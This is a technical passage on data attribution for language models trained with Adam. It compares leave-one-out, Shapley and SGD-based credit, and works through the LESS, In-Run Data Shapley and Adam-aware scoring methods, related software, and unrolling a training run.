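*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in another setting. It splits a transformer's gradient into three components to find which produced a learned feature. Adam's step is not the sum of the steps that the components would have produced alone. To get parts that add up to the real step, the paper keeps a separate first moment for each component and divides all three by the same denominator, computed from the full gradient.

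The same method would work for training examples. It would divide the step Adam took among them, but it would not give the step Adam would have taken without a particular example, because removing that example would also change the denominator.

The two can differ widely at the first step, where Adam moves each parameter by η against the sign of the batch gradient. If a batch has two examples whose gradients for one parameter are 5 and −1, the batch gradient is 2 and the parameter falls by η. Without the second example, the batch gradient would be 2.5 and the step would be the same. Without the first, the batch gradient would be −0.5 and the parameter would rise by η.

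Suppose the query's gradient is 1, so lowering the parameter by η lowers the query's loss by η. In units of η, the benefit is 0 for an empty batch, 1 for the first example alone, −1 for the second alone and 1 for both. The first example adds 1 to an empty batch and 2 to a batch that holds the second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The second adds −1 to an empty batch and 0 to a batch that holds the first, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

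| Way of assigning credit | Gradient 5 | Gradient −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out for this step | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Separate first moments, shared denominator | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| SGD-based score | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The query's loss falls by 1. Leave-one-out credits add up to 2, and the SGD-based scores add up to the fall that an SGD step would have caused. All four rules rank the examples in the same order here, but the ratio of the second example's harm to the first example's help is zero for leave-one-out, a third for the Shapley value and a fifth for the other two. If the first example's gradient were 500 instead of 5, its SGD-based score would rise a hundredfold, but its leave-one-out effect and Shapley value would not change.

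Leave-one-out can also give no example any credit, as it does with duplicate documents. If three examples all have a gradient of 1, removing any one of them leaves Adam's first step unchanged, so each gets zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third. Computing Shapley values for large batches requires a simplification. Ding and colleagues hold the optimiser's state fixed within each step, which restores additivity.

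### The immediate effect of removing an example

After the early steps, one example usually changes the denominators so little that calculus can estimate the effect of removing it. Deng and colleagues remove the example gradually. They replace gₜ with gₜ − s·a, where s = 0 keeps the example and s = 1 removes it, and they take derivatives at s = 0. For each parameter:

dmₜ/ds = −(1 − β₁) a

dvₜ/ds = −2(1 − β₂) gₜ a

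The factor 2gₜ comes from differentiating the square of the gradient. Applying the bias corrections and the chain rule to Adam's update gives

dθₜ₊₁/ds = ηₜ a · (M − V), with

M = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) · 1/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

V = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹) · m̂ₜ gₜ / (√v̂ₜ (√v̂ₜ + ε)²)

M is the effect through the first moment, and V is the effect through the second. They oppose each other when m̂ₜ and gₜ have the same sign. If the example's gradient has that sign too, removing the example shrinks the numerator of Adam's step but also the denominator, which partly restores the step. The dot product of dθₜ₊₁/ds with the query's gradient gives the immediate change in the query's loss, which is positive for a helpful example, as in TSLOO.

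The formula that Deng and colleagues print for dθₜ₊₁/ds is missing the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂. Both factors come from differentiating m and v, and both appear in their algorithm and in Liu and Li's derivation of the same expression. Without them, V would be a hundred times too large relative to M at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

Once the bias corrections have faded, and if ε is negligible, the ratio of the two effects is

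V/M ≈ (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁) · mₜgₜ/vₜ

With β₁ = 0.9, the first fraction is 0.01 at β₂ = 0.999 and 0.5 at β₂ = 0.95. Deng and colleagues use β₂ = 0.95 for their handwritten-digit models and 0.999 for the language model Llama 3.2-1B, so the second moment can matter much more in their smallest experiments than in their largest.

The other fraction, mₜgₜ/vₜ, is about 1 for a parameter whose gradient stays steady. If the gradient fluctuates independently around zero from step to step, the fraction averages 0.1, because the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in mₜ and the older ones are unrelated to it. Across these two cases, V is typically between 0.1% and 1% of M at β₂ = 0.999, and between 5% and 50% at β₂ = 0.95.

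At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so M and V both equal 1/|g|, ignoring ε, and cancel. This agrees with the sign step, since a slight change in the batch gradient does not change its sign. But the derivative is therefore zero for both examples in the batch with gradients 5 and −1, even though removing the first would reverse the step.

The cancellation fades as the averages build up a history. For a parameter with a constant gradient and β₁ = 0.9, V/M develops as follows:

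| Training step | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 100th | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,000th | 0.50 | 0.016 |

Short fine-tuning runs can end before the ratio gets close to 0.01. Deng and colleagues fine-tune Llama on 512 examples in batches of 8, which takes 64 steps. If the averages start at zero, the ratio for a constant gradient is still 0.16 at the last step.

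The derivative also leaves out the quadratic part of the change in v. Liu and Li show that the change in m is exactly linear in the change to the gradient, while the change in v is not. Removing an example changes v by (1 − β₂)(a² − 2gₜa), and the derivative keeps only the −2gₜa term. In the two-example batch, removing the first example means a = 2.5 and gₜ = 2, so the linear part is −10(1 − β₂) and the exact change is −3.75(1 − β₂). In large batches, a is usually much smaller than gₜ and the linear part is accurate, except for parameters on which the examples' gradients nearly cancel.

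### The total effect through the second moment

At β₂ = 0.999, removing an example changes the current step very little through v, but the change in v persists for about 1/(1 − β₂) = 1,000 steps because it is multiplied by β₂ at each step. At β₂ = 0.95, it persists for about 20 steps.

Suppose m, v and the learning rate η stay constant during that time. The example's effects through the first moment then add up to ηa/√v. Its effects through the second moment add up to −ηa · mg/(v√v), where g is the batch gradient at the example's own step. The second total is mg/v times the first in size, and neither depends on β₁ or β₂. A larger β₂ spreads the second total over more steps without changing it.

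Since g is typically about as large as √v, the total depends mainly on m/√v, the size of Adam's step divided by the learning rate. In practice, m also changes direction over a thousand steps, so its positive and negative values partly cancel, and only its persistent part contributes fully to the total.

Ding and colleagues tracked the median of m̂/(√v̂ + ε) during training. It fell quickly at first, then settled at around 0.01. For a typical parameter, the total effect through the second moment would then be about 1% of the effect through the first. Independent, normally distributed gradients would give a median of about 0.15 at β₁ = 0.9, so the measured value is surprisingly low, possibly because many parameters rarely receive a sizeable gradient. Such a gradient fades from m within a few dozen steps but remains in v for a thousand or more. The median also reveals little about the parameters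 with the highest ratios, and a particular query may depend on those.

Results from Liu and Li's classifiers are consistent with this. Changing only v produced 3% of the full 12-step response in the convolutional network and 1.5% in the fully connected one. Adding the change in v to the changes in the parameters and m slightly reduced the response in 15 of 16 convolutional networks and 13 of 16 fully connected ones, as expected from the minus sign in front of V. But at β₂ = 0.999, twelve steps cover only about 1% of the total weight of a change in v, so these figures do not bound its effect over a long run.

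Liu and Li followed the effect for 32 steps in the artificial problems. Changing only the second moment, v, produced a peak response about 30% as large as the full response. Successive batches in those problems are strongly correlated, which keeps m large relative to √v, and the averages had only 40 steps of history. The second moment therefore matters most early in training and for parameters with steady gradients.

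### Parameters with little gradient history

Neither fixed denominators nor derivatives work well for a parameter that almost never receives a gradient, such as a weight in a rare token's row of the input embedding table. Suppose that both averages for this parameter have decayed to nearly zero, and that one example then supplies the whole batch gradient, so that gₜ = a. Late in training, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m becomes 0.1a and v becomes 0.001a². Adam moves the parameter by

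η · 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2η

whatever the size of a, as long as ε is negligible. Removing the example removes the entire move.

The derivative is still zero, because a slightly smaller gradient would shrink m and √v in the same proportion. A first-order formula therefore gives the example no credit for moving this parameter, even though no other example moved it. Fixing the denominator at its value before the step overestimates the move, predicting about 100η for a = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁸. Fixing it at its new value, which already includes the example, gives the correct move of 3.2η.

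Liu and Li tested the effect of such a mismatch in three Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they changed m without making the matching change to v, the loss on Wikipedia text shifted by 8.6 to 50, compared with about 0.01 when they changed both. The models had taken only 500 steps on one short sequence each, which probably left many token rows with almost no gradient history. Ordinary training would not change m alone, and Liu and Li tested only one batch per model, so the figures illustrate how closely the two averages depend on each other but do not measure a normal attribution error.

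### Gradient clipping and weight decay

Many training runs clip the batch gradient before Adam uses it. If its length ‖gₜ‖ exceeds a limit c, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by c/‖gₜ‖. Treated as a constant, this factor does not affect the order of examples within a batch. But removing an example also changes the length of the batch gradient, and with it the scale of every other example's contribution. To first order, removal changes the clipped gradient by

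−(c/‖gₜ‖) · (a − gₜ(gₜ · a)/‖gₜ‖²)

The second bracket is the part of a perpendicular to the batch gradient, so an example whose gradient points exactly along the batch gradient gets no credit while clipping is active. The clipped gradient would be the same without that example. Deng and colleagues clip at a length of 1 in their Llama runs, but their derivation has no term for clipping, so clipping may contribute to the error of their scores on the steps where it was active.

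Weight decay is simpler to handle because its effect at the current step depends only on θₜ, which is the same with and without the example, so it doesn't contribute to the example's immediate effect. At each later step, it shrinks the difference between the two runs by a factor of 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, it shrinks the difference by about 26% over 10,000 steps. This lowers the credit of early examples relative to late ones, but it doesn't change the ranking within a batch if the decay applies to all parameters equally. The curvature of the loss also alters the difference at later steps, and it can change the ranking within a batch because its effect depends on the direction of the difference.

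## Scoring one training step with Adam's own update

Following an example through Adam's running averages requires a record of every later step. A method that takes less compute scores a single step, as TracIn does, but takes the dot product of the query's gradient with the update Adam would make on the example instead of the example's raw gradient. This accounts for Adam's per-parameter rescaling but leaves out most delayed effects.

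Xia and colleagues built LESS this way to choose data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and answers. Using a few examples of a particular skill as queries, LESS selects the 5% of about 270,000 pairs that should most improve that skill.

### The update vector in LESS

Let m and v be Adam's running averages just before a step, and let g be the gradient of training example z alone. LESS computes the update that would follow if z were the next batch:

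m′ = (β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) / (1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹)

v′ = (β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²) / (1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹)

Γ(z) = m′ / √(v′ + ε)

The parameters would move by −ηΓ(z), so the Taylor expansion predicts that the query's loss would fall by η u · Γ(z), where u is the query's raw gradient.

Using this formula to choose data is circular, because the averages m and v depend on the training examples the method is supposed to choose. Xia and colleagues get around this with a short warm-up run that makes four passes over a random 5% of the data and saves a checkpoint after each pass. Each checkpoint supplies the model parameters, m, and v. An example's score is a sum over the four checkpoints, weighted by the average learning rate of each pass. The learning rate falls during training, so they use the average to keep an example from scoring higher merely because it would come early in a pass.

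The scores therefore describe the warm-up run, and Adam's averages will be somewhat different in the final run on the chosen data. A longer warm-up helped a little. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B and averaged its results on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The average was 49.3 with a warm-up on 5% of the data and 50.5 with a warm-up on all of it. Without a warm-up it was 46.2, about the same as the 46.0 from random selection. But the version without a warm-up also used the SGD formula, because the optimiser's state from Llama's pre-training was not available. This state is also unavailable to anyone who has only a model's published weights.

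### Treating each example as a batch of one

In a batch of b examples, z contributes only g/b to the batch gradient, but Γ includes g at full weight. Xia and colleagues show that this does not change rankings under SGD, because the factor 1/b is the same for every example. They add that an analogous formula "follows straightforwardly for Adam" but do not derive it.

The claim is correct if Adam's denominators are fixed and the score is a dot product. Changing b then multiplies the part of the score that depends on the example by a constant. It is no longer exact when the denominators respond to g, as they do in Γ. Suppose that one entry of g is c times the parameter's root second moment √v. After the early steps, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and leaving out momentum and ε, the entry adds the following to Γ:

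0.1c / √(0.999 + 0.001c²)

This is 0.1 for c = 1 but only 3.0 for c = 100, and it cannot exceed about 3.2. In a batch of 32 where no other example has a gradient on that parameter, both values of c would be 32 times smaller, and the larger entry would count almost 100 times as much as the smaller one, compared with 30 times under the batch-of-one formula.

Such extreme entries should be uncommon. If gradients are mostly independent noise, averaging 32 of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of √32, so a single example's entries are typically about 5.7 times √v. At that size, their contribution to Γ falls by less than 2% when β₂ = 0.999, but by more than a third when β₂ = 0.95.

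The formula does have an advantage for parameters with almost no gradient history, such as a rare token's row in the embedding table. A lone gradient moves such a parameter by about 3.2η. Γ reproduces this move whatever the batch size, but a score that uses the denominator from before the step can overestimate it enormously.

### Cosine similarity in place of the dot product

LESS uses the cosine between u and Γ(z), which is their dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, because the dot product alone favours short answers. An example's loss is the average over the tokens of its answer, so its gradient is an average of token gradients, which partly cancel. Longer answers therefore tend to have shorter gradient vectors, and Xia and colleagues found that Γ also gets shorter as answers get longer.

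The table gives Llama-2-7B's benchmark results under each way of selecting data, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets.

| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105) | 52.7 (105) | 38.9 (105) |
| Dot product | 47.3 (11) | 52.3 (20) | 37.4 (19) |
| Cosine | 50.2 (15) | 56.2 (44) | 41.5 (101) |

The dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Xia and colleagues don't attribute this to the Taylor approximation. They think it would be ideal to select individual tokens, since only some tokens in an answer help, but this takes too much compute for large models.

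Cosine similarity solves the length problem, but the score no longer estimates a change in loss. An example with a tiny gradient can outrank one that would lower the query's loss much more, and the scores no longer add up to a step's effect on that loss.

Using a cosine also lets momentum affect the ranking. Γ contains β₁m, which is the same for every example. In a dot product with fixed denominators, this shared part adds the same amount to every score. In a cosine, it changes the direction of each example's vector by a different amount. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), the shared part of Γ is (0, −1), and two examples P and Q add the vectors below.

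| Example | Own part of Γ | Dot product, with or without the shared part | Cosine without the shared part | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Q | (0.3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Q scores higher under LESS's cosine because its gradient happens to cancel the momentum in a direction that doesn't affect the query. In practice, the batch-of-one assumption limits this effect by giving the example's own gradient a large weight. If gradients are mostly noise and the warm-up run uses batches of 32, the own part of Γ is typically about 2.7 times as long as the shared part. If the formula used the example's true share of the batch, the shared part would be much longer than the own part.

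### Making the vectors small enough to store

A gradient for Llama-2-7B has seven billion entries, which is too many to store for 270,000 examples. LESS shrinks the gradients in two steps. First, it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in the warm-up run, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the gradient covers less than 2% as many parameters. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which leaves 8,192 numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that such random projections often preserve dot products approximately.

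Adam's rescaling has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes parameters that have different denominators. Suppose a projection adds the two entries of a gradient, and Adam's scaling factors for them are 1 and 0.1. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) both project to 7. Rescaling them first gives projections of 3.4 and 4.3, which can't be computed from 7 alone.

Computing the vectors took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU), and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new skill then takes less than a minute. If the skill has several subtasks, LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask, scores every training example on each subtask, and keeps the example's highest score.

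Comparing Adam and SGD scores on LoRA parameters may understate how much the choice of formula matters when all parameters train. LoRA usually leaves the embedding table and the output layer frozen, and these contain the rows for rare tokens, where gradient sizes differ most.

### Replacing the update with the gradient's sign

Early in training, Adam's step is close to the sign of the gradient. If fine-tuning stays in this early phase, as some earlier theory suggests, one could replace Γ with sign(g), which doesn't require m and v. Xia and colleagues tested both this and the SGD formula on Llama-2-7B, using the full dataset for warm-up and selecting 5% of the data.

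| Selection by | Average | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's update | 50.5 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| SGD formula | 49.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Sign of the gradient | 47.8 | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 |
| Random choice | 46.0 | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |

On average, scoring with the sign of the gradient achieved 40% of the improvement that Adam's update made over random selection, while the SGD formula achieved 82%. Approximating Adam can therefore work worse than ignoring it. The sign equals Γ only when Adam's moving averages have no history. After a warm-up run, they do, and the sign gives an entry at a hundredth of its usual size the same weight as one at ten times its usual size. Most entries in a single example's gradient may be little more than noise, but the sign gives them the same weight as the others.

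In the table, the average with the SGD formula rose from 46.2 without a warm-up to 49.7 with one, and Adam's update added another 0.8. Most of the gain therefore came from taking gradients along a relevant training run, not from changing the formula. These are benchmark results after selection, so they are only indirect evidence about which formula estimates an example's effect more accurately.

### Scoring every step during training

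LESS evaluates its formula at four checkpoints. In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes scores at every step while the model trains. It starts from a utility for one SGD step. For a subset S of the batch Bₜ, the utility is the fall in the query's loss if only the examples in S contribute to the step:

Uₜ(S) = ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ − (ηₜ/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), q), summed over z in S

Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign. The utility of the whole run is the sum of the utilities of its steps, so an example's Shapley value for the run is the sum of its values at each step. To first order, each step contributes (ηₜ/b) u · g, as in TracIn.

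Every step starts from the parameters that training on the full dataset produced, so the sum does not describe a model trained on S alone. The scores leave out any effect that removing an example would have had on later steps.

Wang and colleagues also derive a second-order version, which subtracts a term for the interaction between examples:

(ηₜ/b) u · g − ½(ηₜ/b)² g · HG

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss, and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. If the batch contains many near-copies of an example, the second term is large and reduces the credit each copy gets. For GPT-2, including this term lowered the relative error of the predicted loss change from under 10% to under 4%, but roughly doubled the training time.

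The first-order version adds almost no time, because of a technique that Wang and colleagues call the "ghost" dot product. Training normally computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, and computing each example's gradient separately is far slower. The ghost dot product avoids forming the separate gradients. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight in row j and column k is then xⱼδₖ, so two vectors describe the whole matrix. For a training example with vectors x and δ and a query with vectors x′ and δ′, the dot product of their gradients is

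Σ xⱼδₖx′ⱼδ′ₖ = (x · x′)(δ · δ′)

Ordinary training already computes x in the forward pass and δ in the backward pass, so adding the query to the batch gives every example's dot product with the query in one backward pass. The training code then builds the parameter update from the same vectors, excluding the query's.

For text, each example has one pair of vectors per token, and the formula adds up the products over all pairs of positions. This saves memory when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer, where T is the number of tokens. For GPT-2's layers of 768 by 3,072 weights and texts of 1,024 tokens, 2T² is 2.10 million and the number of weights is 2.36 million, so the method saves only a little memory. For its 768-by-768 layers, forming the gradients uses less memory. Wang and colleagues measured an overall speed more than 30 times that of a direct implementation. However,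 the queries must be available before training starts.

Wang and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model with AdamW but scored its data with the SGD formula. They explain that Adam's normalisation prevents a direct extension of the ghost technique, and they consider SGD an effective stand-in.

### Why Adam's denominators break the factoring

A small example shows the problem. Let the training example have x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 1), and let the query have x′ = (1, 1) and δ′ = (2, −1). The gradient matrices, written row by row, are

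training example: (3, 1), (6, 2)

query: (2, −1), (2, −1)

Multiplying entry by entry gives 6 − 1 + 12 − 2 = 15, as does the ghost formula, 3 × 5. If Adam's factor is 10 for the last weight and 1 for the other three, the training example's rescaled gradient is (3, 1), (6, 20), and the score becomes 6 − 1 + 12 − 20 = −3. The two rows are no longer multiples of each other, so the matrix is not the outer product of any two vectors x and δ, and the score can't be computed from two short dot products.

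There is a way around this if the factors are the same for every training example. Multiplying the training gradient by a factor and then by the query's gradient gives the same result as rescaling the query's gradient first. One can therefore form the query's gradient matrix, multiply it entry by entry by Adam's factors, and call the result R. The score of each training example is then

Σ xⱼRⱼₖδₖ

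This requires one full matrix per layer for the query but none for the training examples. It doesn't work when the denominators include the training example's own gradient, as they do in Γ, because the factors then differ for every example.

The original ghost formula would still work if each weight's factor were the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The optimiser Adafactor has factors of this form because it stores only row and column averages of squared gradients. Adam stores a separate average for every weight, so its factors generally don't have this form.

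### The Adam-aware version

Ding and colleagues extend In-Run Data Shapley to Adam. They score an example by the dot product of the query's gradient with a full Adam update, putting the example's gradient into both running averages. This update is the same as LESS's Γ apart from the position of ε, but LESS uses the cosine instead of the dot product. Their fixed-state assumption is that mₜ₋₁ and vₜ₋₁ keep their recorded values whichever examples are used in the step.

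That still leaves the example's squared gradient in the denominator. To remove it, they write A = √v̂ₜ₋₁ + ε for the denominator before the step and approximate the new one with a first-order Taylor expansion:

1/(√v̂ₜ + ε) ≈ 1/A − Cᵥg²/(2A³), with Cᵥ = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹)

The numerator of Adam's step is

m̂ₜ = C₁mₜ₋₁ + C₂g, with C₁ = β₁/(1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) and C₂ = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹)

Multiplying the two expressions gives four terms:

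| Term | Depends on the example through | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| C₁mₜ₋₁/A | nothing | Yes |
| C₂g/A | g | Yes |
| −C₁Cᵥmₜ₋₁g²/(2A³) | g² | No |
| −C₂Cᵥg³/(2A³) | g³ | No |

Ding and colleagues drop the last two terms as negligible, because the ghost technique needs a score that is linear in g. With positive values for helpful examples, what remains is

score ≈ ηₜ u · (C₁mₜ₋₁/A) + ηₜ u · (C₂g/A)

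The correction to the denominator appears only in the two terms the method drops, so nothing from the linearisation remains in the final formula. The example-dependent part is C₂ times the dot product, with the denominators fixed at their values from the previous step. In effect, the method computes the rescaled score u · Dg and adds a history term that is the same for the whole batch.

The dropped terms matter more when g is larger. If an entry of g is c times the denominator A, the g³ term is Cᵥc²/2 times as large as the linear term. After the early steps, with β₂ = 0.999, this ratio is 0.05% for c = 1 and 5% for c = 10. With β₂ = 0.95, it is 2.5% for c = 1, and the two terms are equal in size at c = 6.3.

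These errors are measured against a formula that treats the example as the whole batch. In a large batch, a single example barely changes the denominator, so the truncated formula may be more accurate than the formula it approximates.

### What the shared history term does

The history term adds the same amount to every score in a batch, so it leaves the ranking within a step unchanged, but it can change a score's sign and how examples from different steps compare. In the table, examples 1 and 2 form one batch, and example 3 comes from a later batch in which momentum was raising the query's loss.

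| Example | History term | Own term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Example 2 is harmful but gets a positive score, and example 3 is the most helpful of the three but ranks last. The history term can easily dominate like this. If the batch gradient stays steady from step to step, the history term is nine times the average own term at β₁ = 0.9. Over many passes through shuffled data, each example is scored with many different history terms, so their effect partly averages out. This averaging doesn't happen in pre-training, where a model often sees each document only once.

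A filter that relies on the sign of a score is especially vulnerable, such as the one Wang and colleagues used to remove every text with a negative overall contribution, about 16% of their data. Under the Adam-aware formula, such a filter could keep harmful texts that happened to appear when momentum was lowering the query's loss.

The scores also add up to the wrong total. Adam's step contains the momentum once and the average of the two gradients, so the predicted fall in the query's loss for the first batch is 0.9 + (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 1.0, but the two scores add up to 2.0. In general, the scores for a batch of b examples add up to b times the predicted fall. Dividing every score by b corrects the total, but an example with a zero gradient would still get a share of the history term. This violates the Shapley condition that an example which never changes the utility gets a score of zero.

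The problem comes from the step in the proof that sets an example's marginal contribution equal to a whole Adam update. Adding an example to a subset does not add the momentum again, because Adam would apply the momentum even if the batch contributed nothing. If one measures the utility relative to that empty step, and keeps the denominators fixed, the first-order Shapley value is

(ηₜ/b) C₂ u · (g/A)

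This formula has no history term, so anyone using the Adam-aware score to compare examples from different steps should subtract that term, which is easy because the method computes it separately.

Without the term, an example gets credit only for the tenth of its gradient that Adam applies immediately. If the learning rate, the denominators and the query's gradient change slowly, every example's score is too low by about the same factor, so the ranking is still right.

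### Speed and accuracy of the approximation

Ding and colleagues measured the computing resources needed for scoring on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), using batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each on one A100 GPU. The direct method runs a separate backward pass and Adam update for every example.

| Method | Samples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW training without attribution | 92.41 | 5,179.0 |
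| Adam-aware scores with the ghost technique | 87.85 | 5,179.6 |
| Adam-aware scores computed directly | 25.58 | 12,965.0 |

Training with the approximation runs at 95% of normal speed, so speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer the SGD formula when the queries are known in advance.

To check the truncation, Ding and colleagues compared the approximate scores with those from the full formula and found a Pearson correlation of 0.98. For 50 random training examples in the first ten steps, the Pearson correlation was 0.75 and the rank correlation 0.85. This drop is expected because Cᵥ is about 1/n at the n-th step. For an entry as large as its denominator, the g³ term is 25% of the linear term at the second step and 5% at the tenth, and single examples often have entries larger than the denominator. At the first step, A is just ε, so the approximation has no usable denominator.

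Ding and colleagues describe the ten-step test as a worst case that bounds the error, but a correlation over 50 examples from one model can't establish a bound. Both formulas also contain the same history term, so if the comparison pools examples from different steps, that shared term accounts for part of the 0.98 correlation. The correlation shows that the shortcut reproduces the longer formula, but the test doesn't check whether the longer formula matches the effect of removing an example from training.

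### Software for optimiser-aware scores

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that makes these scores easier to compute. It attaches to an existing training program and records the vectors x and δ for each layer during the backward pass. If the user passes in the optimiser, the library converts every example's gradient into an Adam update using LESS's batch-of-one formula, but with ε outside the square root, and stores only the result. This has to happen during training because the next step overwrites m and v. Users can switch off the conversion for the query, whose gradient should stay raw. In this framework, LESS is TracIn with converted training gradients and a cosine in place of the dot product. Users can run it at every step or only at checkpoints.

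Storage is harder than for SGD-based scores. For a raw gradient, a library can project x and δ separately without forming the full matrix, but Adam's rescaling requires the individual entries. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a random mask, which keeps a fixed random selection of weights in each layer. The library computes only those entries from x and δ, and each entry still corresponds to one weight with its own m and v.

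The mask discards information, and the loss can be substantial. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with an AdamW method that also follows effects through later steps. They averaged the scores from ten separate masks and compared them with measured TSLOO effects:

| Weights kept per layer in each mask | Rank correlation with TSLOO | Time for 64 queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.68 | 10 |
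| 8,192 | 0.76 | 28 |
| All | 0.85 | 1,137 |

With the smallest masks, the error from compression may be as large as the error that an optimiser-aware formula is meant to remove.

The library can also record m before and after each update, which can be used to compute the batch gradient that Adam received after any clipping. Formulas that track an example's effect on the second moment need this gradient.

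*Bergson* provides a simpler option for models that have finished training. When it collects gradients from a checkpoint, it can normalise them with second moments from Adam or Adafactor. This accounts for the rescaling of parameters but leaves out momentum, so it avoids the history term. It still requires a saved copy of the second moments.

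## Following an example's effect through the rest of an AdamW run

LESS and In-Run Data Shapley estimate an example's effect at the step where the model trains on it. Leaving out an example changes the parameters slightly, so every later batch produces slightly different gradients, and each later step changes the difference in parameters again. By the end of training, the effect may have grown or almost vanished. A method that predicts TSLOO has to follow the difference through all these steps, which researchers call unrolling the training run.

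### Unrolling SGD

Suppose a rerun omits example z from step t, and let Δθₖ be the rerun's parameters minus the original parameters at a later step k. Under SGD, the difference immediately after step t is (ηₜ/b)g, where g is z's gradient and b is the batch size. Both runs then use the same batches, so the difference changes only because their batch gradients differ. Hara and colleagues estimate that gap with a first-order Taylor expansion. Let Hₖ be the Hessian of the batch's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The gap is then about HₖΔθₖ, which gives

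Δθₖ₊₁ ≈ FₖΔθₖ, with Fₖ = I − ηₖHₖ

If n is the last step and u is the query's gradient at the final parameters, repeating this gives

TSLOO(z, t) ≈ u · Fₙ Fₙ₋₁ ⋯ Fₜ₊₁ (ηₜ/b) g

Hara and colleagues call the difference in parameters the SGD-influence of the example. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference shrinks by 10% per step along a direction with curvature 1, so 0.5% is left after 50 steps. It stays the same along a flat direction, and grows by 1% per step, or 64% over 50 steps, along a direction with curvature −0.1.

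Evaluating the formula from left to right takes the least computation. The calculation starts with u at the end of training and goes back one step at a time, replacing u with u − ηₖHₖu at each step. The dot product of the current u with (η/b)g scores each example in that step's batch, so one pass backward through training scores the whole training set for one query. Software can compute Hₖu without forming the matrix Hₖ, but it needs the parameters from every step.

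In tests with 200 training examples and models trained with SGD, the average Kendall's τ between estimated and measured effects was 0.93 to 0.95 for logistic regression. For small neural networks, it was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on two others. Effects are harder to estimate for networks because their curvature changes as the parameters move. Hara and colleagues' error bound for such models contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues' TSLOO bound does not grow with the number of steps, but it requires a suitably decreasing learning rate and further assumptions. Both results are upper bounds for SGD, so they don't show how large the error is in a real run.

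The formula assumes, as in SGD, that removing an example changes only the parameters and that later steps subtract η times the change in the gradient. Adam multiplies that change by its rescaling factors D, so with fixed denominators and no momentum, Fₖ would be I − ηₖDₖHₖ. For a parameter with curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a root second moment of 0.1, the SGD formula predicts that 74% of a difference survives 300 steps, compared with only 5% when Adam's factor is included.

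Glentis and colleagues measured denominators far smaller than 0.1 in a language model, so the SGD formula could miss nearly all of the fading in such a run.

### Scoring examples before the queries are known

Hara and colleagues' backward pass starts from a query, so each new query needs another pass. In the formula for TSLOO, everything to the right of u is independent of the query, so Wang and colleagues compute that part once for each training example and call the result the example's data value embedding. Scoring a new query then takes one dot product per example.

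They avoid second derivatives with the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation, which replaces the Hessian with the average of ggᵀ over the batch. Here ggᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. The embeddings then follow from a recurrence that runs backwards from the last step. A running matrix C starts at zero, and at each step the method computes the embedding E of every example in the batch and then updates C:

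E(z) = (ηₜ/b)(g − Cg)

C ← C + Σ E(z)gᵀ, summed over z in Bₜ

The term Cg is the part of the example's effect that later training removes. Suppose ten identical documents are each a separate batch, each gradient has length 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The last document's embedding has length 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the first 0.039. If a document's gradient is perpendicular to all the later ones, its embedding has the full length of 0.1.

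Because this version of the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature, the estimated difference between the runs can't grow at ordinary learning rates, whereas it can with the true Hessian.

C has one row and one column per parameter, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients by random projection and then treat each layer separately. For the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the embeddings took 171 gigabytes of disk space. After training, the method computed 668 embeddings per second, compared with 42 examples per second for an efficient implementation of influence functions.

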